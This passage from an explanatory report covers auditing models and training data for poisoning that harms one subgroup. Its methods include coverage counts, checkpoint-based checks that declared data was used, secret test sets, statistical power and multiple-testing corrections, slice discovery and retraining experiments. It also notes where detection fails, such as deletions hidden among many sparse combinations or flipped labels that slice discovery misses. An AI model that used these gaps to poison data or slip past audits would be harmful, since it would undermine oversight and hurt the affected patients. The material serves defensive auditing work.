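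Coverage tests also produce many false alarms. In a sample of 1,000 Airbnb listings with 13 attributes, Asudeh and colleagues found several thousand combinations of attribute values that fell below a minimum of 50 listings, most of them defined by five or six attributes. Some combinations have few examples because they are unlikely or impossible, such as teenagers with graduate degrees or pregnant men. An expert has to rule these out and then decide which of the others should have had more examples. An attacker's deletion could easily go unnoticed among so many combinations.

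All these counts require recorded attributes, so an auditor cannot use them to directly check a subgroup defined only by similarity, such as a cluster of photographs that a network represents similarly. An auditor with a trusted sample from the same source could form clusters in that sample and compare each cluster's share of the sample with its share of the training set, but would have to know which kinds of cluster to look for.

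### How removing a group can improve a fairness score

Fairness scores are a poor substitute for these comparisons. They measure differences between the groups present in the data, so removing the group with the worst outcomes can improve the scores. Duong and Conrad (2024) give a small example in *Trusting Fair Data*, which is about deleting records to make training data fairer. Their score is the largest gap between any two groups in the rate of positive labels, which is demographic parity applied to the data instead of a model's decisions.

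The example has four people in three groups. Groups 0 and 1 each have one member, with a positive label. Group 2 has one positive and one negative member, so its rate of positive labels is 50%, and the largest gap between groups is 50 percentage points. Deleting both members of group 2 reduces the gap to zero. Deleting only the negative member also reduces it to zero and keeps all three groups.

Duong and Conrad therefore add two requirements. The first is group coverage, meaning that every group must still appear in the data. The gap cannot exceed 1 (100 points), so they give any data set with a missing group a score slightly above 1, which is worse than any data set that includes everyone. The second is to keep data loss low, measured as the share of records removed:

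$$\text{loss} = 1 - \frac{|D_{\text{kept}}|}{|D|}$$

A search algorithm balanced narrowing the gap against losing data. On COMPAS, one setting narrowed the gap in the training data from 21 points to 1 but kept only 54% of the records. A setting that gave data loss more weight kept 94% and narrowed the gap to 15 points. Models trained on the reduced data were not consistently fairer on test data, so a smaller gap in the training data does not guarantee fair predictions.

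Both requirements would improve an audit, since they penalise removing a whole group and removing many records. But coverage requires only one record per group, and calculating it requires an outside list of the groups that should be there. The better solution in the four-person example also leaves group 2 with no negative labels, so a model could not learn from that group what a negative case looks like. In the hospital data, leaving out 38 young women's records would remove only 0.4% of the 10,000 patient records, and women under 40 would still be well represented.

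### Proving which data a model was trained on

Even if the data set is complete, the developer may not have trained the model on all of it. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) describes a way to check this. The developer gives an auditor the training data, the code and a series of checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. The auditor then tests whether training on those data could have produced those checkpoints.

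Repeating the whole training run would take too much compute, so the auditor checks the model's loss on the declared examples instead. Just after a language model trains on an example, its loss on that example tends to drop relative to its loss on held-out examples. If the developer skipped some of the declared examples, the loss on those should not show this drop.

The test works as follows:

1. For each held-out example, measure how much the model's loss improved between two checkpoints, and find the cut-off for the worst tenth.
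2. Take a sample of the examples that the developer claims to have used between those checkpoints, and find the share that fall below the same cut-off.
3. Divide that share by 10%, the share of held-out examples below the cut-off.

The result is an estimated upper limit on the proportion of declared examples that the developer skipped. If 4% of the declared examples fall below the cut-off, the developer skipped at most about 40% of them. If the developer skipped all of them, they should behave like held-out examples, and the estimate should be about 100%.

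Choi and colleagues tried this on GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, skipping 0%, 5%, 50% or 95% of the data in a segment of training. By checking only 1% of the examples, they could consistently tell segments with skipped data from those without. A high result does not prove that the developer skipped anything, so the auditor has to retrain that segment to confirm it. Their new tests together add about 1.3% to the computation used in the original training, not counting any retraining.

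The method is unlikely to detect a few missing examples. Choi and colleagues accept that any check that takes much less compute than full retraining will almost certainly miss such small changes, and a subgroup may make up far less than 5% of a segment. An auditor could test only the declared examples from one subgroup and compare them with held-out examples from that subgroup, but Choi and colleagues did not try this.

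A more basic limit is that the test can show that a model was not trained on some of the declared examples, but not that the declared list is itself incomplete. If the hospital's employee never supplied the young women's records, an honest developer would declare the 10,000 records it received and pass the test.

A method from Choi and colleagues can, however, make the list harder to falsify after training. The developer calculates a random seed from the hashes of all the declared examples. The seed determines the model's starting parameters and the order of its training data, so changing a single example would produce a completely different order. If the developer added the missing women to the list after training, the list would no longer match the checkpoints. If the hospital had kept hashes of its own records, it could also check which of them were on the list.

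These checks are not a formal proof, and the experiments covered only language models. The auditor also needs access to confidential data, code and model parameters.

### What EU law requires

Article 10 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, sets requirements for the training, validation and test data of systems the Act classes as high-risk. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the system's purpose. It must also have suitable statistical properties for the people on whom the system will be used. Providers have to examine the data for possible biases and identify gaps that would prevent compliance. The article sets no minimum count or share for a subgroup and does not specify which outside comparison to use.

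These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as assessing people's creditworthiness, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. In general, systems already on the market by the relevant date have to comply only if their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

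A lack of technical standards contributed to the delay. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that only one of the standards meant to help providers of high-risk systems comply had been published by then, and it covers quality management. Providers therefore have no official standard for deciding when data are "sufficiently representative".

The 2026 regulation does make some of the necessary counts easier. An auditor cannot count records by ethnicity, for example, without processing sensitive personal data. The new Article 4a allows such processing in exceptional cases where it is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, and extends the permission beyond providers of high-risk systems. The organisation must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. It must also keep the sensitive data from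 other parties and delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends. These conditions protect the people in the data but could make it harder to involve an outside auditor or compare a later version of the data set with an earlier one.

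## Testing a trained model for damage to a subgroup

An auditor can test a trained model for damage to a subgroup without seeing the training data or knowing what is missing from it. Injecting or deleting training examples harms the subgroup by causing the model to make errors, which also appear on new cases. Such a test can show that the model performs poorly for a subgroup, but finding out why usually requires retraining the model.

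### A test set out of the suspect's reach

The auditor first needs test cases that the suspected party could not have altered. In the X-ray study by Kulkarni and colleagues, the attacker also flipped validation labels, so missed cases of pneumonia counted as correct answers.

A test set drawn at random from the training data shares that data's faults, so it is not enough for detecting damage to a subgroup. If a hospital employee removed the records of young women with a disease, a random tenth of the remaining records will lack them too. *Machine learning for medical imaging* describes such random splits as common practice and argues that test data must match the population on which the model will be used.

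*Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) is non-binding guidance from the FDA, which regulates medical devices in the US. According to the law firm King & Spalding, the guidance recommends test data that are independent of the training data and generally come from several other sites. A dishonest supplier of training data cannot tamper with test data from these sites. However, the sites may also have different patients and equipment, so a model can do worse there even if nobody poisoned its training data.

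The test set has to stay secret and unchanged. *LLM Olympiad* (2026) proposes encrypting the test set and publishing a hash of it, so that anyone can later check that nobody altered it. In TrojAI, a US programme on detecting backdoors, research teams submitted their software to NIST, which ran it on its own machines against data it had not released, according to the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026). *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) suggests adding canary data, distinctive records that help an auditor later detect whether a developer trained a model on the test set.

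### Subgroups, types of error and intersections

The auditor lists the subgroups to test before looking at any results, because someone who chooses them afterwards will tend to pick those that did badly by chance. The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, a draft from January 2025, recommends a statistical plan that includes the subgroup analysis, according to Mondaq's *AI May Make Your Device More Efficient*. A list for a poisoning audit should also include small groups, groups the model can easily tell apart, and any that looked too small when the auditor checked the data set.

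For each subgroup, the auditor measures each type of error separately, giving priority to the one that matters most for the decision. In one of its medical examples, *KAISEN* (Roy, Girmachew and Chavan, 2026) compares how many sepsis cases a model misses in each group at a fixed alarm rate, because every hour of delay in treatment lowers the chance of survival.

The next step is to test subgroups defined by more than one attribute, such as sex and ethnicity. In *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained models on three large X-ray collections and measured how often they wrongly reported "no finding" for patients who were ill. In one collection, the rate was higher for Hispanic women than for white women, a difference that a comparison of all women with all men would hide. The smallest subgroups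 did not consistently have the highest rates, and the researchers left out any with 15 or fewer members because the estimates would have been unreliable.

### How many test cases an audit needs

If a model is right about a share $p$ of a subgroup, its measured accuracy on $n$ test cases has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With 100 cases and 90% accuracy, this is 3 percentage points, so the measured figure will usually fall somewhere between 84% and 96%. To detect a difference between accuracies $p_1$ and $p_2$ in two independent samples, each sample needs about

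$$n = (1.96 + 0.84)^2\; \frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 sets the test's power, its chance of detecting a real difference, at 80%. Detecting a fall from 90% to 85% takes about 680 cases in each sample, and detecting a fall from 90% to 80% takes about 200. With 100 cases in each, the test would reliably detect only falls of about 15 points or more.

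These totals count only people for whom the error is possible. A model can miss a disease only in people who have it, so if 10% of a subgroup has the disease, finding 680 such patients means testing about 6,800 members.

An auditor who has two versions of a model can use fewer test cases by testing both on the same people, since only the people on whom the versions disagree affect the comparison. Suppose the suspect version is wrong and the other is right for 7.5% of people, while the reverse is true for 2.5%. Detecting this 5-point drop in accuracy takes about 310 people in total.

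Testing many subgroups creates false alarms. If an auditor tests 100 unharmed subgroups at the 5% level, about five will appear harmed, and with independent tests the chance of at least one false alarm is over 99%. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests, so the auditor tests each subgroup at the 0.05% level. This raises the size needed for each sample from about 680 to 1,600 to detect a 5-point fall, and from about 200 to 470 to detect a 10-point fall.

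The Benjamini–Hochberg correction is less strict. The auditor calculates a p-value for each subgroup, which is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the subgroup were unharmed, and sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. With 100 subgroups, the $k$-th smallest has a limit of $k \times 0.05/100$. The auditor finds the last p-value within its limit and flags that subgroup and all those before it. For example, a tenth p-value of 0.004 is within its limit of 0.005, so the auditor flags at least ten subgroups. If the tests are independent, this keeps the expected share of false alarms among the flagged subgroups to at most 5%.

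*Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (Tang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) uses this correction in a method tested on the COMPAS rearrest data. The method flagged African-American men under 25 for a higher rate of positive predictions than average, and Caucasian women for a lower one.

In the smallest subgroups, even extreme results may not be statistically significant. Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, calculated how one-sided a model's decisions must be to reach significance at the 5% level. If the model rejects half of the population, it must reject at least 9 members of a group of 10. If it rejects 90% of the population, even rejecting every member of a group is significant only if the group has at least 35 members.

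*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) defines this limit as the point at which the statistical uncertainty exceeds the gap being measured. It proposes scoring each subgroup only by the part of its gap that chance cannot plausibly explain. Suppose the measured gap is 15 points. If its confidence interval, the range of true gaps consistent with the data, runs from 4 to 26 points, the score is 4. If the subgroup is smaller and the interval runs from −3 to 33, the score is 0 because the interval contains zero. A score of 0 does not show that the subgroup is unharmed, since the true gap could still be as large as 33 points. An auditor should therefore report such a subgroup as unresolved, not clear, and state the smallest gap the test could have detected.

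### Searching for unlisted weak spots

An attacker can choose a subgroup that no auditor would think to list, such as a cluster of similar-looking photographs. Slice discovery searches for such groups automatically. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) defines an error slice as a coherent group of cases on which the model's average loss is higher than its average loss on the whole population by a chosen margin.

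Domino, a widely used method from 2022, turns each test case into a representation, usually with a separate network. It then forms clusters whose members have similar representations, the same true label and similar predictions from the model. The auditor ranks the clusters by error rate and looks for what their members have in common. The search needs held-out cases because the model usually fits its training data almost perfectly. If that data is poisoned, the model may fit the false labels too, and its mistakes would be counted as correct.

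Liu, Bhatia and Fetit (2026), in *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation*, planted failures in chest X-ray models and searched for them with a version of Domino. For one failure, which resembled deletion, they trained a model to recognise enlarged hearts but made side views only 2% of its positive examples. For another, which resembled label flipping, they changed 30% of the positive labels on frontal X-rays to negative. The table shows the average share of a slice's ten highest-ranked images that came from the harmed group.

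| Information used to form clusters | Few positive side views | Flipped frontal labels |
|---|---|---|
| Image | 62% | 67% |
| Image, report and metadata | 74% | 51% |
| Report and metadata | 85% | 74% |
| Metadata | 91% | 36% |
| No clustering (all errors) | 30% | 67% |

Slice discovery worked well for the scarce side views, especially with metadata, which recorded the view directly. For flipped labels, only three of the seven combinations of information that Liu and colleagues tried did better than looking at all the model's errors. Results improved when the harmed group's share of the test set rose from 20% to 30%, but most targeted subgroups would make up far less than 20%. The figures are also optimistic because each search produced up to five slices and the researchers scored the one that best matched the planted group, whereas a real auditor would not know which slice that was.

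*CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods on four image collections with known weak spots. With ordinary networks, Domino scored between 44% and 75% on a similar measure, and Spotlight, which looks for dense regions of high loss, never exceeded 25%. The paper's own method scored between 78% and 100%, but it works only on a model that first predicts named attributes, such as a bird's size, and then predicts the label from them. Building such a model normally requires attribute labels or another system to supply them.

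These benchmarks may overstate how well the methods work. *GH-ESD* (2025) notes that they mostly cover image classification with simple misleading patterns, such as a bird's background. None of these experiments used a ClusterMatch attack, in which the attacker also picks a cluster of similar representations. Slice discovery should work well against that attack, provided the auditor's network groups the images much as the attacker's does.

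Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, applied Domino to real medical images without planting anything. They formed the clusters using the model's predictions but not the true labels. In chest X-rays, they found subgroups with accuracy below 60%, while most were near 90%. In skin lesion images, the model correctly classified only 5% of one subgroup of 738 images, almost all of which were benign. Comparisons by recorded attributes such as age and sex had missed these subgroups.

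Some cluster will always have the highest error rate, and chance will make that rate look higher than it is. The auditor should therefore form the clusters on one set of cases and measure their error rates on another, as Bissoto and colleagues did.

### Gaps without an attacker

Even a large, confirmed gap is evidence of harm but not of tampering. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues had no attacker in their study, yet in their largest single dataset, the models wrongly reported "no finding" more often for women, Black and Hispanic patients, people under 20 and Medicaid patients, who often have low incomes. The models also wrongly reported illness less often for these groups, so they were not simply less accurate for them. An attacker who relabelled these groups' illnesses as "no finding" would produce the same pattern, so even the type of error cannot show whether someone tampered with the data.

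The researchers suggest several ordinary causes. Software had extracted the labels from radiologists' reports, and nobody had checked whether it was equally accurate for every group. The reports could also reflect doctors' tendency to underdiagnose some patients. Some groups also had less data or had received worse care. One of the three collections showed a different pattern, with more missed illness among men and people over 80, though its test set contained few patients that old.

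Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, found similar gaps in CheXzero, a model that learns from X-rays and their written reports without separate disease labels. On 666 X-rays, its rate of missed illness varied more by sex, age and race than the rates of three radiologists did. In a Spanish collection, the gap between men and women exceeded 5 points for 31 of 48 findings. Yang and colleagues report extremely small p-values, but these seem to come from comparing repeated resamples of the same 666 images, which would overstate the evidence.

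*Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models*, a systematic review, sorted the sources of bias reported in medical studies. Unrepresentative data accounted for 38% of the instances, algorithm design for 21% and labelling for 19%. These figures measure how often researchers reported each source, not how much harm it caused.

### Separating the causes

An auditor can test for tampering by changing the training data and seeing whether the gap changes. For example, the auditor can leave out a suspect source and retrain the model with the same code. If that source injected false labels, the subgroup should do better without it. The auditor also needs a control model, retrained after leaving out an equal number of similar examples from other sources. But removing an honest source may also help a subgroup. When Rolf and colleagues withheld the largest study from a collection of skin images, the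 model did better on the other studies, although nobody had tampered with the data.

Training time is the main limit on this test, because results vary between runs and several are needed. If a subgroup's accuracy has a standard deviation of 3 points from run to run, the difference in mean accuracy between five models trained without the source and five controls has a standard error of 1.9 points. Only a difference of about 4 points or more would then be clear. Smaller models would take less time to train, but they might not show the same damage.

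A restoration test adds the examples that seem to be missing, or new ones like them. If their absence caused the harm, the model's performance on the subgroup should improve more than it would with the same number of examples from other groups. *HiBug2* (2025) describes a small experiment like this, without an attacker, in which adding 20 matching images from held-out data to fix one weak spot also helped with related ones. The main work is finding and labelling suitable examples, which may be difficult for a rare group, and doing more training runs.

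Restoration alone cannot show whether deletion or injection harmed a subgroup. In the earlier subgroup with 80 positives and 20 negatives, deleting 61 positives leaves 19 positives against 20 negatives, and restoring two of them corrects the prediction. Injecting 61 negatives instead leaves 80 positives against 81 negatives, and adding two new positives also corrects the prediction. But leaving out the source of the injected negatives would repair only the damage from injection.

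The auditor can also train the model on an earlier version of the data. If the gap is missing there, something in the later updates probably caused it. If 16 updates separate a version without the gap from one with it, the auditor can find the responsible update in four comparisons by repeatedly testing the version in the middle, provided that a single update caused the harm. Each comparison takes several training runs, and the owner must have kept the old versions, though keeping them may conflict with deletion requests.

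Influence methods can trace the subgroup's errors to particular training examples. The most accurate methods need about as much computation as another training run, and experts then have to recheck the labels of the highest-ranked examples. If a supplier provided 5% of the data but 60 of the 100 most harmful examples, and most of those 60 have wrong labels, that supplier needs investigating. This test can miss injected examples that hide one another's effects, and it cannot trace errors to deleted examples.

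The table shows what each cause should produce if it acts alone.

| Cause | Leave out suspect source | Add correct examples | Use earlier data | Trace errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False labels from one source | Improves | Improves if there are enough | Gap absent before they arrived | Wrong labels, mostly from that source |
| Deletion from the data set | Little change | Improves | Gap absent before deletion | No clear culprit |
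| Too few examples from the start | Little change or worse | Improves | Gap always present | No clear culprit |
| Biased labels from many sources | Little change | Improves if the new labels are unbiased | Gap always present | Wrong labels from many sources |
| Cases that are hard to classify | Little change | Little change | Gap always present | Correct but ambiguous examples |

All four tests give the same results for an innocent shortage of a subgroup's examples as for deliberate withholding before the first version of the data existed. Only outside evidence, such as the source's own counts, can distinguish them. The tests also cannot show intent, since a faulty script that mislabels a group's records would produce the same results as an attacker. To establish intent, an investigator needs evidence about people, such as access logs and messages.

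Several causes can also act together, and some do not appear in the table. For example, chest drains and heart-monitor wires caused the X-ray gap that Alloula and colleagues describe. Before anyone found that cause, researchers altered the parts of the images that differ between men and women, but this did not close the gap.

Automated diagnosis of unfairness may fail without warning. Roy and colleagues built synthetic patient data with known causes of unfairness and tested a program that distinguishes between two of them: a model's reliance on inputs that stand in for group membership, and unusually unreliable labels in one group. The program was right in all 144 controlled cases. When they set it to examine the wrong inputs, it identified none of the 48 cases caused by the model's reliance on stand-in inputs, and its output gave no sign of a problem.

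### Audits without group labels

Many organisations do not record the attributes an auditor needs, and the law may restrict collecting them. An auditor can use a related attribute instead, as Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues did when they took a patient's type of insurance as an imperfect indicator of income. Another option is to estimate group membership from the data. *Beyond Metadata* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses networks to predict attributes such as age band, sex and image quality from medical images. It corrects the networks' confidence using a small set with known attributes, then works with probabilities instead of assigning each patient to a group. For a poisoning audit, that small set must also come from someone other than the suspect.

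Wrong guesses about who belongs to which group make a gap in error rates look smaller. Suppose the model's true error rates are 10% in group a and 30% in group b, and 80% of the people assigned to each group belong to it. The measured error rate is then $0.8 \times 30\% + 0.2 \times 10\% = 26\%$ for group b and 14% for group a, so the gap appears to be 12 points instead of 20.

If the auditor knows that 80% of the assignments are right, dividing the measured gap by $0.8 + 0.8 - 1 = 0.6$ recovers the original 20 points. *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (2025) makes a similar correction after people check 60 examples for each attribute. An 80% figure based on 60 checks has a standard error of about 5 points. If the true figure were 75% for both groups, the corrected gap would be 24 points, and if it were 85%, about 17. The correction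 also assumes that wrong assignments are unrelated to the model's errors. It would fail if, for instance, blurred images made both wrong assignments and model errors more likely.

Estimating someone's ethnicity creates a record of it, so a rule against collecting ethnicity may also cover estimates. The auditor could instead ask volunteers to state their group for the test alone, but volunteers may differ from other people. Where the law allows it, a separate body could hold the group labels, match them to the model's predictions and give the auditor only the number of errors in each group. That body might have to withhold the smallest counts to protect privacy, which could hide damage to the subgroups that can be poisoned with the fewest injected examples.

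Slice discovery needs no group labels, but it is a poor substitute for comparing demographic groups. The clusters that Bissoto and colleagues found in skin images matched visible features such as a lesion's colour and size, but not patients' sex. The clusters they found in chest X-rays did not match sex, age or ethnicity. A model could therefore be less accurate for one ethnic group in every cluster without any cluster having unusually low accuracy overall.
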